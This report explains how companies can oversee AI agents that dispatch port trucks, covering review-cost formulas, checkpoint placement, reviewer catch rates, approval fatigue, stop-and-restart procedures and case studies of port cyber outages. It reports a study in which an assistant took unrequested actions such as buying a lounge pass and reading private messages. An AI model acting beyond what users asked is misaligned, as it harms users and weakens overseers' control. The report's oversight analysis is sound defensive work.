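Checking a sample of actions afterwards requires the fewest people. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), this kind of oversight covers many cases but detects harm to an individual late. That is usually acceptable for an invoice, because the company can issue a credit, but it is too late for a container release. Samples are better for finding repeated errors, such as an agent misreading a terminal's new page layout all week.

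People can also do some of the oversight before the agent starts. Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 experienced software developers for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* and found that the developers set limits in advance and planned tasks with the agent, as well as watching it and reviewing the results. A dispatcher who sets the day's rate ceilings and approved hauliers at 7:00 makes a few decisions that apply to hundreds of later actions.

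### When a review pays for itself

Let *p* be the probability that the agent's action is wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches the error, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of the review. On average, a review avoids a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it is worthwhile when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose the reviewer catches 80% of errors.

| Action | Chance of error | Loss | Value of a review |
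|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment on the last free day | 2% | $300 | $4.80 |
| Release of a valuable container | 0.01% | $1,000,000 | $80 |

If a reviewer costs $40 an hour and needs six minutes, *c* is $4. Both reviews are worthwhile, though the first only just. Rearranging the rule shows that a review is worthwhile when the error probability exceeds *c* / (*d* × *L*), which is 1.7% for the appointment and one in 200,000 for the release.

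The cost of a review includes the delay it causes. If waiting for approval creates a 2% chance of losing the last slot of the day, the delay adds $6 to the $4 of labour, so a review worth $4.80 costs $10. Fixed programs should therefore check actions before people do. If a program removes 80% of the booking errors, the remaining chance of error is 0.4%, and a human review of each booking is worth only $0.96.

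When a person checks an action after it has happened, *L* is only the part of the loss that the company can still prevent. The rule also assumes that the company can absorb an occasional large loss, so a small haulier that a $1 million claim would bankrupt has reason to review more actions than the formula suggests. A company should not use the formula to put a price on a driver's injury and skip the approval of a dangerous-goods instruction. The law may also require human supervision, whatever the formula suggests.

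#### Choosing the point in the job

When a job has many steps, someone must also decide where to put the checks. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) observed eight people supervising agents and found a recurring sequence. People checked whether the result looked right, searched the history for the first error, told the agent how to correct it, and waited while it redid the work from there. The researchers' model chooses checkpoints that minimise the expected total time these steps take.

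A simplified version shows the trade-off. Suppose a job has ten steps. Confirming a result takes one minute, and so does inspecting or redoing a single step. If something went wrong, searching and redoing take one minute more than the number of steps since the last check. Ignoring mistakes made during the repair, the expected time for one check after *n* steps is

1 + (1 − *r*^*n*) × (*n* + 1) minutes,

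where *r* is the reliability of each step.

| Checks | Steps 95% reliable | Steps 99% reliable |
|---|---|---|
| One, at the end | 5.4 minutes | 2.1 minutes |
| Two, after steps 5 and 10 | 4.7 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
| Ten, one after each step | 11.0 minutes | 10.2 minutes |

A check halfway is justified only for the less reliable agent. In a test with 48 people and simulated agents, Zhou and colleagues' checkpoints cut completion time by 13.5% compared with a single check at the end, and 39 of the 48 people preferred the checkpoints.

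The model measures time in minutes and is based on the assumption that the agent can redo any step. At a port, redoing a draft order takes a minute, but redoing a pickup requires another truck trip. The best place for a check is therefore often just before the first step that the company cannot easily reverse, even if the agent rarely makes mistakes. In the ten-step dispatch job, that step is usually sending the order to the driver.

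### Estimating the chance of an error

The easiest way to get *p* is to have the agent attach a confidence score to each action. But the score comes from the same reading as the action, so an agent that has put a valid container number on the wrong job may still report high confidence in every digit.

Yan found that such a score can be of little help. A language model, Claude Sonnet 5, sorted 120 software tools by their consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, so that a program could block whole categories. The model's sorting let through 14% of the tools that the program should have blocked. Sending the low-confidence cases to a person reduced this only to 11%, and raised the share of harmless tools that the program stopped or questioned from 4% to 7%. Only three of the 120 tools fell below the confidence threshold, and most of the dangerous mistakes had high confidence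 scores.

Logged outcomes are a better basis for estimating errors than the agent's stated confidence. A company can group past actions by the confidence the agent stated and count how many turned out wrong. If 120 of 1,000 bookings marked "95% sure" were wrong, the company can estimate a 12% chance of error for the next one, rather than the 5% the agent's confidence implies.

Zhou and colleagues suggest a way to begin before there is much of a log. The company starts with a benchmark result, treats it as a number of imaginary past cases, and adds its own cases as they occur:

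*p* = (earlier errors + logged errors) / (earlier cases + logged cases).

Suppose a benchmark suggests 2 errors in 100 bookings, and the company then logs 20 errors in 400. The estimate rises to 22 in 500, or 4.4%, and a review on the last free day is now worth $10.56. The company needs separate estimates for different terminals and kinds of action, because an agent may handle one booking site well and another badly. Old cases also become less useful when a site changes or the vendor replaces the model. Zhou and colleagues leave open how much weight to give them.

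This method works for frequent errors but poorly for rare ones. After 1,000 releases without a mistake, the true error rate could still be as high as 0.3%, at 95% confidence. That is thirty times the 0.01% in the $1 million example, and the company would need about 30,000 releases without an error to support the lower figure. Until then, if it cautiously assumes a rate of 0.3%, each review is worth up to $2,400, so people should keep approving releases even though the company has never seen one go wrong.

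### How many mistakes reviewers catch

The 80% catch rate in the examples is high. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe et al., 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a mistake that the supplied tests did not reveal. Participants knew the tests covered only basic functions, but they found and fixed only 28 of 71 such mistakes (39%). At that rate, the review valued at $4.80 would be worth $2.37, which is less than it costs.

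In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did more than run the required tests, but their extra checks were often not ones that would have exposed the mistake. One program was supposed to subtract refunds from a customer's bill but ignored them. Rerunning the supplied example didn't reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the mistake but didn't recognise it. A dispatcher who relies only on a container number's check digit is also using a check that may not reveal the mistake.

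In 79% of the cases where participants missed the mistake, they rated their confidence that the solution met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5, so their confidence was not a useful guide either. The time they spent was a better indicator. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the mistake and 5.8 minutes on the others. Checking a booking takes less time than checking a program, but a company that sets a strict time limit for each review could be paying for reviews that miss mistakes.

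Alertness also seemed to fade quickly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden mistakes right after a task in which the tests had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the real drop may be much smaller. Feedback is a more promising remedy. After participants saw the results of their first three tasks, the share of hidden mistakes they fixed rose from 28% to 51%, although practice may explain part of this. Advanced programmers also fixed more hidden mistakes (57%) than beginners in the programming language (17%), while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

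In Yan's main experiment, 113 people without a software background supervised an assistant through a simulated day. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or reading private messages.

| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed doubtful actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
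| Standing rules written by the person | 10.9 | 39.6% |

People who decided on every action spent about eight seconds on each. Standing rules had a weak result because people mostly used them to postpone decisions. They could set each category of action to "allow", "ask" or "never", and they chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the system then prompted them, they approved two thirds of the unrequested actions. A drayage company that sends every kind of exception to the dispatcher would likewise be postponing its decisions. However, nothing real was at stake in the experiment, and some of the unrequested actions were arguably useful, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight.

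Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked an AI system's suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when the correction took extra effort, or when they had a favourable view of AI. A screen with a one-click "approve" button and a long form for rejections would encourage people to approve wrong suggestions.

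*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found the bias and four that didn't. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task, and the evidence was much weaker among experts who did work like their own. Experienced dispatchers, who have to phone the customer when a container goes astray, may well do better than 39%. But they also work under time pressure and see far more cases in a day than these participants did. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) also cites several systems in which agents working with a person outperformed fully autonomous ones, so a modest catch rate is no reason to drop human review.

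Repeated approval requests make it harder for people to stay careful. According to the Singapore Consensus, Anthropic and Perplexity both identify a central weakness called approval fatigue, in which users get used to confirmation requests and stop reading them. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, only 30.8% of survey respondents reviewed changes step by step. Several interviewees skipped the agent's explanations because there was too much to read.

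There is much less evidence for a loss of skill. One person interviewed by Dissanayake and colleagues felt that their coding skills were "getting rusty", but nobody tested this. The concern is still reasonable, since the more skilled participants caught more mistakes. A dispatcher who has done nothing but approve bookings for two years may no longer notice when a delivery is booked after 15:00 at a warehouse that never accepts deliveries that late.

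### Staffing an ordinary day

A company that handles 1,000 containers a day can expect 114 exceptions if each step is 99% reliable. At six minutes each, reviewing them takes 11.4 hours. One reviewer on an eight-hour shift can finish 80, leaving 34 for the next day. Two reviewers would be busy for 71% of their combined 16 hours.

The remaining 29% of the reviewers' time keeps the queue short. If exceptions arrive at random and the time per case varies around six minutes, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of about six minutes with two reviewers. If the number of exceptions rises by 30%, the reviewers are busy 93% of the time, and the average wait grows to about 36 minutes if the higher rate lasts. By then, the appointment that needed a decision may be gone. A third reviewer would cut the wait at the usual volume to less than a minute, which is worth paying for only if short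 delays are expensive.

These hours cover only repairs. If the company also wants someone to spend a minute approving each driver's order, it needs another 16.7 hours of work a day, more than the exceptions take.

### When a storm makes many jobs fail at once

Suppose high winds close a terminal at 10:00 and it cancels 200 of the company's appointments. Two reviewers can together handle 20 cases an hour, but about 14 ordinary exceptions still arrive each hour. That leaves time for only six cancelled appointments an hour, so clearing the backlog would take about 33 working hours. It would take ten hours even if the reviewers ignored everything else.

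Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, studied this kind of queue for remote centres that help driverless cars, where a single request can create many tasks at once. They show that with large batches, the queue grows suddenly and then shrinks at the speed the staff can work. A large team normally needs proportionally less spare capacity than a small one, because random peaks partly cancel out. But when a storm affects every job at once, the peaks don't cancel out, so a company twice the size gets a batch twice as large and needs twice as many extra people.

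Few companies can keep those people on standby for bad weather, so most have to reduce the number of decisions. Many of the 200 jobs will have the same terminal, number of free days left and choice of new slots. If the agent sorts the jobs into ten groups and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each group, one person can finish in less than two hours. But a wrong decision then affects 20 containers, so *L* in the review rule is 20 times larger and each group deserves a more careful review than a single job.

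The order in which people review cases also matters. A container on its last free day should come before one with three days left, even if its cancellation arrived later. A program can rank cases by the expected loss that a review would avoid per minute of review time. While a case waits, the agent should not change existing bookings and orders. Silence should not count as approval, because the agent would then take more actions without review when people are busiest.

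### One operator for many cranes

Ports have two decades of experience with people supervising several machines. Automated stacking cranes, which store containers in the yard, handle most moves by themselves and alert a remote operator when something is wrong. *Port Infrastructure* (2024), a report by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a semi-automated version in which a person guides the container through the final inches.

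Published ratios of cranes to operators vary widely. ABB, which sells remote-control systems for cranes, gives a figure of about 25 automated stacking cranes per operator. In Port Technology's *Watch ABB’s Final #RemoteCraneOperators Video*, an operator at Long Beach Container Terminal describes operators at three desks "babysitting" 32 cranes. Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Labor Requirement in Conventional versus Fully Automated Terminals* gives three to four yard cranes per supervisor. The ship-to-shore cranes that load and unload vessels usually still have one operator each, because so much of their work needs a person. According to Industry USA's *Quay crane automation targets port efficiency gains*, ABB is trying to change this with a system in which operators supervise several of these cranes.

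The number of cranes one operator can oversee depends on how much attention each crane needs. An operator who is busy 70% of the time has 42 minutes in each hour to divide among them.

| Equipment | Machines per person | Attention available per machine and hour |
|---|---|---|
| Stacking cranes, ABB's figure | 25 | 1.7 minutes |
| Stacking cranes, Long Beach | 10.7 | 3.9 minutes |
| Automated yard cranes, Port Economics, Management and Policy | 3 to 4 | 10.5 to 14 minutes |
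| Ship-to-shore cranes | 1 | 42 minutes |

Road vehicles are closer to the lower end. *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) simulated remotely driven freight trucks. In the simulation, 125 remote drivers replaced 250 in the cabs, and trucks waited no more than 4 to 10 minutes on average for a driver. Fewer drivers were enough because trucks didn't need one between trips, though each moving truck still needed its own.

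In dispatch, it is useful to measure how many minutes of attention each job needs before choosing a ratio of containers to reviewers. Two reviewers can cover 1,000 containers a day, or 500 each, only if the estimate of 114 exceptions a day at six minutes each is right. If there are 200 exceptions, the same two people are overloaded.

The comparison is limited because a crane that can't place a container stops and alerts an operator, whereas an agent that has misread a delivery order carries on. Crane ratios therefore describe how many visible problems one person can handle. GAO looked for data on the effects of port automation and found none available, so these ratios can't be used to tell how many problems operators miss.

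Crane control rooms have also had to deal with fatigue. In *Off the dock* (Hughes), ABB's head of port sales says that sufficient breaks can limit stress and that a colleague can easily take over the cranes during one. Dispatchers can cover for each other in the same way only if open cases are in a shared queue rather than one person's inbox.

### Autonomy scores and review triggers

A company might hope to take its approval thresholds from a published framework. Trumpler, Furlan de Assis and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment*, propose a score for supply-chain agents that software can calculate from a log. If *N* is the number of tasks an agent carries out, *N*ᵢ the number it set for itself and *N*c the number on which it consulted someone, then

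initiative rate = *N*ᵢ / *N*

consultation rate = *N*c / *N*

autonomy score = *w*₁ × initiative rate + *w*₂ × (1 − consultation rate).

The weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ add up to 1. Suppose a dispatch agent carries out 12 tasks for a container, sets nine of them itself and consults a dispatcher on two. With equal weights, its score is 0.5 × 0.75 + 0.5 × 0.83 = 0.79.

The score doesn't depend on which two tasks the agent asked about. An agent that asks before two status queries and releases the container by itself gets the same 0.79 as one that does the reverse. If the agent splits its lookups into 12 additional small tasks, the score rises to 0.90, although the agent's powers are the same.

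Trumpler and colleagues tested the score in 240 runs of the Beer Game. Higher scores were associated with lower costs for the distributor and higher costs for the retailer, while the results for the factory and the wholesaler were not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that companies close to the customer may benefit from tighter human oversight. Their experiment can't show this, because the simulated user approved every request and so never corrected a decision.

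The framework sets no level at which a person must approve an action. It is presented mainly as a monitoring tool, and it could work well as one. For example, if an agent's consultation rate halves in the week after a model update, someone should find out why, even if no customer has complained.

In *Flowr*, Bandara, Gore and colleagues (2026) describe a system they built as a proof of concept with a large supermarket chain. The system's agents prepare purchase orders and delivery plans, and a manager approves them before anything goes out. The purchasing agent flags an item for special attention if its confidence in the demand forecast is below 0.70, if no supplier has a reliability score above 0.80, or if demand is more than 40% above the four-week average.

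These triggers are easy to apply, but they ignore the size of the loss. In a sample run, the agent flagged a $399 order for avocados because a promotion had raised demand by 52%, but did not flag a $5,890 order for bread. If a review costs $4 and catches 80% of errors, it is worth paying for when the chance of losing the order's value is above 1.3% for the avocados and 0.09% for the bread. The confidence threshold is also far too low to reuse for a booking agent. If that agent's scores were accurate, an action with a score of 0.75 would be wrong one time in four and still not be flagged, even though a review is worth paying for when the chance of a $300 loss is above 1.7%.

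Supply chain managers found Flowr's output useful, rating its purchase orders 4.7 out of 5 and valuing its flags. The ratings don't measure how many bad orders the managers would have caught.

Neither system therefore gives a drayage company numbers it can adopt. Flowr's demand trigger suggests a better kind of rule, because a program can calculate it from sales records without relying on the agent's stated confidence. In port dispatch, similar triggers include a haulier that has never worked for the customer, a changed destination, a rate above the target, and two records that list different consignees. The company can start with these and adjust them once its own log shows which ones catch real errors.

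### What the reviewer sees and what the log holds

A reviewer who sees only "Approve booking change?" has nothing to check. Suppose the agent wants to move a pickup to the next day because of a customs hold. The screen should show:

- **The action and its effect.** Move container CSQU3054383 from 14:00 today to 9:00 tomorrow, which adds $300 in demurrage because today is the last free day.
- **The evidence.** The terminal's record with the time of the lookup, next to the relevant line of the delivery order as an image, so that the reviewer doesn't have to rely on the agent's summary.
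- **The reason for asking.** The specific rule that stopped the action, here an extra charge above the agent's limit.
- **What nobody has checked.** The agent has not reached the customs broker, so the hold may already be gone.
- **The deadline.** The reviewer has until 13:00, and the present appointment stays in place if there is no answer.
- **The choices.** Approve, change the time, reject or ask the broker, each with about the same effort.

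The fourth item matters most because people in the programming experiment took passing tests as proof of more than the tests covered. Dissanayake and colleagues propose that future systems show what a passed check establishes and which requirements remain untested. A link can provide the agent's full reasoning for the few cases that need it.

The log has to allow someone to reconstruct the decision later and to improve the estimates in the review rule.

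| Log entry | Use |
|---|---|
| Original message and each record consulted, with times | Shows what the agent could have known |
| Versions of the model, its instructions and the fixed rules | Separates errors from before and after a change |
| Proposed action, stated confidence and the rule that triggered the review | Tests whether the score and the rule find errors |
| What the screen showed, who decided, how long it took and what they changed | Measures the cost of reviews and reveals hasty ones |
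| Confirmation from the terminal or other company | Shows whether the action took effect |
| Final outcome, such as the gate record, extra charges or a complaint | Corrects the estimates of *p* and *L* |

The software that carries out the actions, not the agent, should write the log entries, and the final outcome must come from an outside record. If the log counts every approved action as correct, each mistake a reviewer misses makes the agent look more reliable.

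The catch rate *d* needs a separate test, since a log contains no record of errors that nobody noticed. A company can insert known errors into the review queue and block them from going further. If reviewers catch 40 of 50, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89%. The planted errors have to resemble the agent's real ones, such as a valid container number on the wrong job, because obvious errors like a misspelled name would inflate the estimate.

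## Stopping, working manually and recovering after a failure

Some mistakes get past every reviewer. When a dispatcher finds one that affects dozens of jobs, switching the agent off prevents new mistakes but doesn't undo what it has already done. Trucks keep driving to the terminal, the booking site keeps holding slots, and a warehouse that was given a delivery time that morning still has a crew waiting. The company has to reverse what it can and, until the agent runs again, rely on manual fallback, the procedure by which people keep cargo moving when the automated system is down.

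### What an off switch leaves behind

Stopping an agent abruptly can create new problems. If the dispatch system holds each driver's order for ten minutes before sending it, the orders already in the queue still go out. A booking request that timed out may have produced an appointment, but nobody is checking for it any more. The agent may also have been watching 200 released containers for new customs holds, and the dispatchers may not know that they now have to do this.

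A company can rarely erase an action, because other companies have already responded to it. Instead, it has to take a second action that offsets the first, which software engineers call a compensating action. For example, it can cancel an appointment it booked or issue a credit note for a wrong invoice. This often fixes only part of the problem. A cancelled slot goes back to the terminal, but another haulier that found the day full may have sent its truck elsewhere, and a driver who wasted a morning cannot get that time back.

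### Six steps to a safe stop

1. **Block new actions.** Like an approval rule, the block belongs in the software that carries out the agent's actions. The company withdraws its permission to book, send and pay, and freezes any delayed orders and automatic retries. The agent can keep its read access if nobody suspects an intruder.
2. **List unfinished actions.** The list comes from the log and the outside systems, not from the agent's memory of what it did. Each entry needs a status: requested, accepted, carried out or unknown.
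3. **Find what the company can still cancel.** Each action has its own deadline. A driver's order is easy to withdraw until the truck leaves, and a container release until the container does.
4. **Notify partners.** Whoever will act soonest hears first, which usually means drivers. Each message should give the original booking or order number and state whether the job is cancelled or only postponed. Sudden changes also look like fraud, so dispatchers should expect partners to call back and check.
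5. **Reconcile the records.** Staff compare the company's records with the terminal's, and with where the containers and trucks really are.
6. **Restart in stages.** The agent first only reads and reports, then drafts actions for approval, then acts by itself at one terminal, and finally returns to the rest.

The steps overlap in practice. A dispatcher who sees six trucks heading for the wrong place should call the drivers before finishing the list.

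The restart needs particular care because an agent that has been off for a day finds hundreds of overdue tasks. It might send every customer yesterday's reminder, or rebook containers that people have already collected. Before the agent regains permission to act, someone should close or update the old tasks and test the agent on the message that caused the failure.

A dispatcher who knows what caused a failure can stop only the affected work. If the agent has misread one ship's timetable, for example, the dispatcher can block bookings for that ship and let the agent continue with the rest of the day's work. When the cause is unknown, or someone outside the company may be controlling the agent, stopping it completely is safer, even though people must then take over all its work at once.

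### Forty appointments from a wrong arrival time

Suppose a shipping line postpones a ship's arrival from 06:00 on Wednesday to 06:00 on Thursday. The line's email gives the new time, but the agent uses the old one from further down the thread and books 40 pickups for Wednesday afternoon and evening. This example assumes a terminal that accepts import bookings before the containers are unloaded. Pier 400 would have rejected these bookings because the containers were still on the ship.

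At 13:30 on Wednesday a dispatcher notices that the berth is empty. Of the agent's 55 bookings for that day, 15 are for containers that are ready. Cancelling all 55 would wrongly cancel those 15, so the dispatcher selects the jobs to cancel by ship and voyage. The costs below are assumptions, except for the $150 for a wasted trip, which an earlier example also used.

| How far the job has gone | Jobs | What the company can reverse | Cost that remains |
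|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment only | 20 | The appointment | None |
| Order sent to the company's own driver, truck still parked | 10 | The appointment and the order | Two idle hours at $30 each, $600 in total |
| Company's truck on the road | 6 | The appointment; the truck can turn back | $150 a trip, $900 in total |
| Outside haulier hired | 4 | The appointment and the hire | Cancellation fee of $200 each, $800 in total |

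Half of the jobs cost nothing to undo and the other half cost $2,300. The dispatcher calls the six drivers first, because one of them might still collect an empty container nearby, which would save part of the trip. The dispatcher then calls the four hauliers and, after them, the ten parked drivers, before making the cancellations at the terminal. Evening slots should be cancelled first because other companies still have time to use them.

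The 40 containers now need slots after the ship's actual arrival. If Thursday has only 25 left, 15 containers must wait until Friday. They incur no demurrage, since free time starts only after unloading, but their owners get them a day later than if the agent had originally booked Thursday. Cancelling the Wednesday slots can't recover that day, because other hauliers took Thursday's slots while the agent was holding Wednesday's.

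If the dispatcher had noticed the mistake on Tuesday evening, before any orders went out, all 40 jobs would have been in the first row. A guardrail could have caught it even earlier by comparing the ship's arrival time in the agent's request with the terminal's berth schedule.

### Maersk, Nagoya and DP World Australia

Three well-documented port outages show how manual fallback works at a much larger scale. Two began with malware and the third with an intruder in a company's network, and AI agents did not cause any of them.

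#### Maersk, 2017

On 27 June 2017, malware called NotPetya reached Maersk through a program for filing Ukrainian tax returns. In Maersk's *Q2 2017 · Earnings Call Transcript* (2017), chief executive Søren Skou says the malware made all the company's applications and data unavailable for a while, but that Maersk lost no data. Local staff worked around the failure by hand, and most applications were back within two weeks.

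The Los Angeles Times article *Cyberattack cost Maersk as much as $300 million and disrupted operations* (2017) describes employees improvising with Twitter, WhatsApp and Post-it notes. According to Skou, affected terminals could not move cargo for up to two days, but the newspaper reports that Pier 400 was closed for longer, from 27 June to 1 July.

Maersk's cargo volumes did not fall until the week after the attack, so a company that judged such a failure by its first few days would badly underestimate it. Maersk normally loaded about 210,000 forty-foot containers a week. It still loaded 212,000 in the week of the attack, because so much cargo was already in the system. Volumes then fell to 160,000 and 180,000 in the next two weeks before returning to 200,000. Skou put the total loss at around 70,000 containers, although the two bad weeks alone imply about 80,000.

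Maersk's *Interim Report Q2 2017* (2017) estimated that the 2017 cyberattack would cost $200 million to $300 million, and Maersk's *2017 Annual Report* raised the lower end of that range to $250 million. The annual report also attributes lower cash flow at Damco, the group's freight forwarder, to the attack's disruption of operations and invoicing. When staff move a container using a handwritten note, someone must later work out from the same note whom to bill.

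#### Nagoya, 2023

Five container terminals and a central gate at the Japanese port of Nagoya share one terminal operating system. Ransomware, which encrypts a victim's data so that criminals can demand payment, stopped the system in July 2023. An interim report by Japan's transport ministry describes what happened almost hour by hour.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 4 July, 06:30 | Operators find that the system has stopped |
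| 07:30 | A printer produces the ransom note |
| 10:30 | Operators decide to put restoration first |
| 14:00 | Technicians find that the attack has encrypted all the servers |
| Wednesday 5 July, 12:00 | Technicians finish restoring 45 virtual servers |
| 21:00 | Scans find malware on the restored servers |
| Thursday 6 July, 07:15 | The servers are clean, but two main programs cannot exchange data |
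| 14:15 | The programs work together again, and staff start comparing records with the containers in the yard |
| 15:00 | The first terminal reopens |
| 18:15 | The last terminals reopen |

Restoring the servers took a little over 29 hours. Cleaning them, reconnecting the programs and starting the yard check took another 27 hours before the first terminal could open. A recovery plan based only on the time needed to reload a backup would have underestimated the total by almost half.

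The attackers probably entered through a remote maintenance connection. Anyone on the internet with a valid username and password could use it, and the operators had not fixed published security flaws in the equipment. The ministry could not be certain how the attackers got in because the attack had also encrypted the system's logs.

The outage affected about 20,000 containers and delayed 37 ships by up to about 24 hours. Crews kept loading and unloading from printed work lists, and apparently no ship skipped the port. By the ministry's count, trucks stopped moving containers in and out of the terminals for about three days. Crews could work manually only because some employees had done the job before the system existed. The port had a continuity plan for natural disasters but none for a system failure.

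#### DP World Australia, 2023

DP World runs container terminals in Melbourne, Sydney, Brisbane and Fremantle. On Friday 10 November 2023 its staff noticed suspicious traffic on the company's network and disconnected it from the internet. According to DP World's *Cybersecurity incident*, this also cut the communications that the terminals needed to deal with trucks. The intruder stole employees' personal data, but Maritime Professional's *DP World Says Hackers Stole Australian Ports Employee Data* reports that the company found no ransomware. The landside stoppage therefore resulted from the company's own decision to disconnect. That decision may well have been right, but a company that might have to do the same needs to know beforehand which operations depend on the connection.

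Maersk, whose ships used the terminals, told customers that cargo operations on the ships continued, but import containers could not leave the terminals and export containers could not enter (Maersk, 2023). Industrial action caused some of the delay, as it was already making ships wait three to six days.

DP World says it returned to "full operations" at 09:00 on Monday 13 November, but customers saw a slower recovery. Insurance Journal's *Cyber Attack Against Australia Port Operator Causes Massive Container Backlog* (2023) reports a backlog of 30,000 containers, of which the company expected to move 5,000 that day. On Tuesday, Maersk said the restart favoured import deliveries, with limited export drop-offs based on ship priority, mainly in Melbourne and Brisbane. The closure had lasted about three days, and DP World had cleared the backlog by 20 November, a week after reopening.

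At both Nagoya and DP World, work on the ships continued while the gate stopped, probably because a crane crew can follow one printed list for hours, whereas the release, charges and appointment have to be checked for each truck at the gate. This is a problem for drayage companies, which depend on the gate.

### Comparing the records with the yard

After an outage, the restored records describe the yard as it was when someone last copied them. Suppose a terminal makes 200 container moves an hour, the system fails at 06:30 and the latest copy is from midnight. Up to

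6.5 × 200 = 1,300

positions are out of date, in addition to any moves that people made by hand during the outage. With hourly copies, the number would be at most 200. A wrong position also affects neighbouring containers, since a crane driver who looks for a box in the wrong stack may move several others to reach it.

Recent backups can contain the same malware as the live system. Nagoya kept only three days of backups, and technicians found malware in them. The ministry therefore recommends copying container data as often as possible and keeping older copies of programs, including some from several weeks earlier. Operators should store the copies away from the live system.

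A drayage company has no yard of that size to inspect, but its records can drift from reality in the same way.

| Company's record | Outside evidence | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment cancelled | Terminal still lists it | Cancel it again and wait for the terminal's confirmation |
| Container waiting at the terminal | Gate-out record shows that it left | Find the truck before sending another |
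| Empty container returned | No gate-in record | Ask the driver and the depot where it is, because detention may still be running |
| Driver has accepted a new order | Driver is following the old one | Call the driver and correct the plan |

The agent can search for such differences because the search needs only read access. If the agent's misreading caused the failure, a fixed program should make the final comparison.

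### The automation project that Auckland abandoned

The Maersk, Nagoya and DP World terminals all returned to the systems they had lost, but Ports of Auckland in New Zealand abandoned automation and went back to manual work permanently. In 2016 the port began a project to automate some of the Fergusson terminal's straddle carriers, tall vehicles that lift a container between their legs and carry it. It planned to finish by late 2019 or early 2020.

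In November 2020 a 70-tonne driverless carrier at Auckland's port went straight on instead of turning left, crossed a low wall and hit a container. RNZ's *Automation flaw at Auckland port causes another setback* reports that a port spokesperson blamed an overloaded control system. The port stopped all 27 automated machines. It moved workers to other cranes and concentrated them on one ship at a time, which slowed the truck side a little but sped up work on the ships.

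A second accident followed on 17 June 2021, when a software fault made an automated carrier hit a stacked container with the one it was carrying. Port Technology International's *Ports of Auckland suspends automated operations* reports that the port suspended automation again and expanded its manual operation to keep freight moving. Nobody was hurt in either accident. A separate system, called a geofence, protected people outside the enclosure by stopping any machine from leaving it, and the port had tested this system more strictly than the software that drove the carriers. An AI agent's guardrails should also be separate from the agent, so that a fault that overloads the agent does not disable the limits on it.

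The Ports of Auckland board ended its automation project in 2022. ChannelLife's *Ports of Auckland ends automation project and loses $65m* attributes the decision to continuing delays, poorer performance than expected, and a lack of confidence in the remaining time and cost. Two independent assessments found that the system needed much more time and money, but neither could determine how much. The final write-off was NZ$63.1 million, according to RNZ's *Ports of Auckland announces $10.3m full year loss*. The new wharf and cranes stayed in use.

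The board's reasons concerned the technology, but a later independent review also found fault with the management. According to The Maritime Executive's *Review Finds Missteps in Failed Auckland Terminal Automation Project* (2022), the business case was inadequate and senior managers had no part in choosing the supplier and the software. RNZ's *Ports of Auckland automation project review finds poor management* adds that personality clashes damaged the working culture.

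The Auckland case is more useful as evidence about returning to manual work than about AI agents, because nothing in these accounts suggests that a language model controlled the robotic carriers. The terminal had automated only part of its operation, so it still had manual machines and drivers when it needed them. Some former drivers had come back in 2020 during a staff shortage. Returning to manual work would have been far harder at a fully automated terminal.

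### Disruptions in 2026

Reports of recent port disruptions do not attribute them to AI dispatch either. The South African operator Transnet Port Terminals detected malware on Friday 4 December and isolated the affected servers, according to *Port delays and Transnet cyber incident threaten imported Christmas stock* (Williams, 2026). On Sunday it declared force majeure, which suspends some contractual duties during events outside a company's control. By Tuesday all its container terminals were loading and unloading ships again and working through a four-day cargo backlog, according to *Transnet Port Terminals resumes container operations* (Gibson, 2026).

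A cyberattack also slowed the three facilities of North Carolina Ports (The Maritime Executive, *Cyberattack Slows Operations at North Carolina's Three Ports*). In Hamburg, strikes and delays to automation reduced throughput, and the terminal operator HHLA lowered its earnings forecast for the year (Strong, 2026, *Hamburg terminal disruptions hit throughput*). The delays were in a terminal's automation programme, not in an agent that dispatches trucks.

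The lack of a reported AI case is weak evidence that such failures are rare, because a three-day terminal closure makes the news but a haulier whose agent books 40 useless appointments has no reason to tell anyone.

### Keeping manual fallback usable

People can replace only part of what an agent does. Suppose an agent handles 1,000 containers a day, and a dispatcher needs 20 minutes to process one by hand. Six dispatchers on eight-hour shifts can then process 144, which leaves 856 waiting. After two days the backlog is 1,712. The time to clear it is

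backlog / (daily capacity after the restart − normal daily volume).

If the company can handle 1,200 containers a day after the restart, clearing the backlog takes almost nine days (1,712 / 200). The agent could process the paperwork much faster, but trucks, drivers and terminal slots set the limit. Keeping spare capacity is expensive, so a company might arrange in advance to hire hauliers for such periods. It also needs to decide beforehand which 144 containers come first. Those on their last free day and refrigerated cargo are obvious candidates.

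The Japanese ministry's report mentions the objection that preparing to do everything by hand is unrealistic, and the arithmetic supports that objection. A smaller, more sensible goal is to keep the most urgent containers moving, know where the others are, and avoid creating records that nobody can reconcile later.

The ministry recommends regular drills for such incidents. It found that many terminal system operators had plans for natural disasters but hardly any had one for a system failure. A drayage company could withdraw its agent's booking rights at one terminal for a morning every three months and have dispatchers take over. The drill would measure the time needed per container, which is now only a guess of 20 minutes. It should include the restart, because Nagoya's longest delays after the servers came back were in cleaning and reconnecting them.

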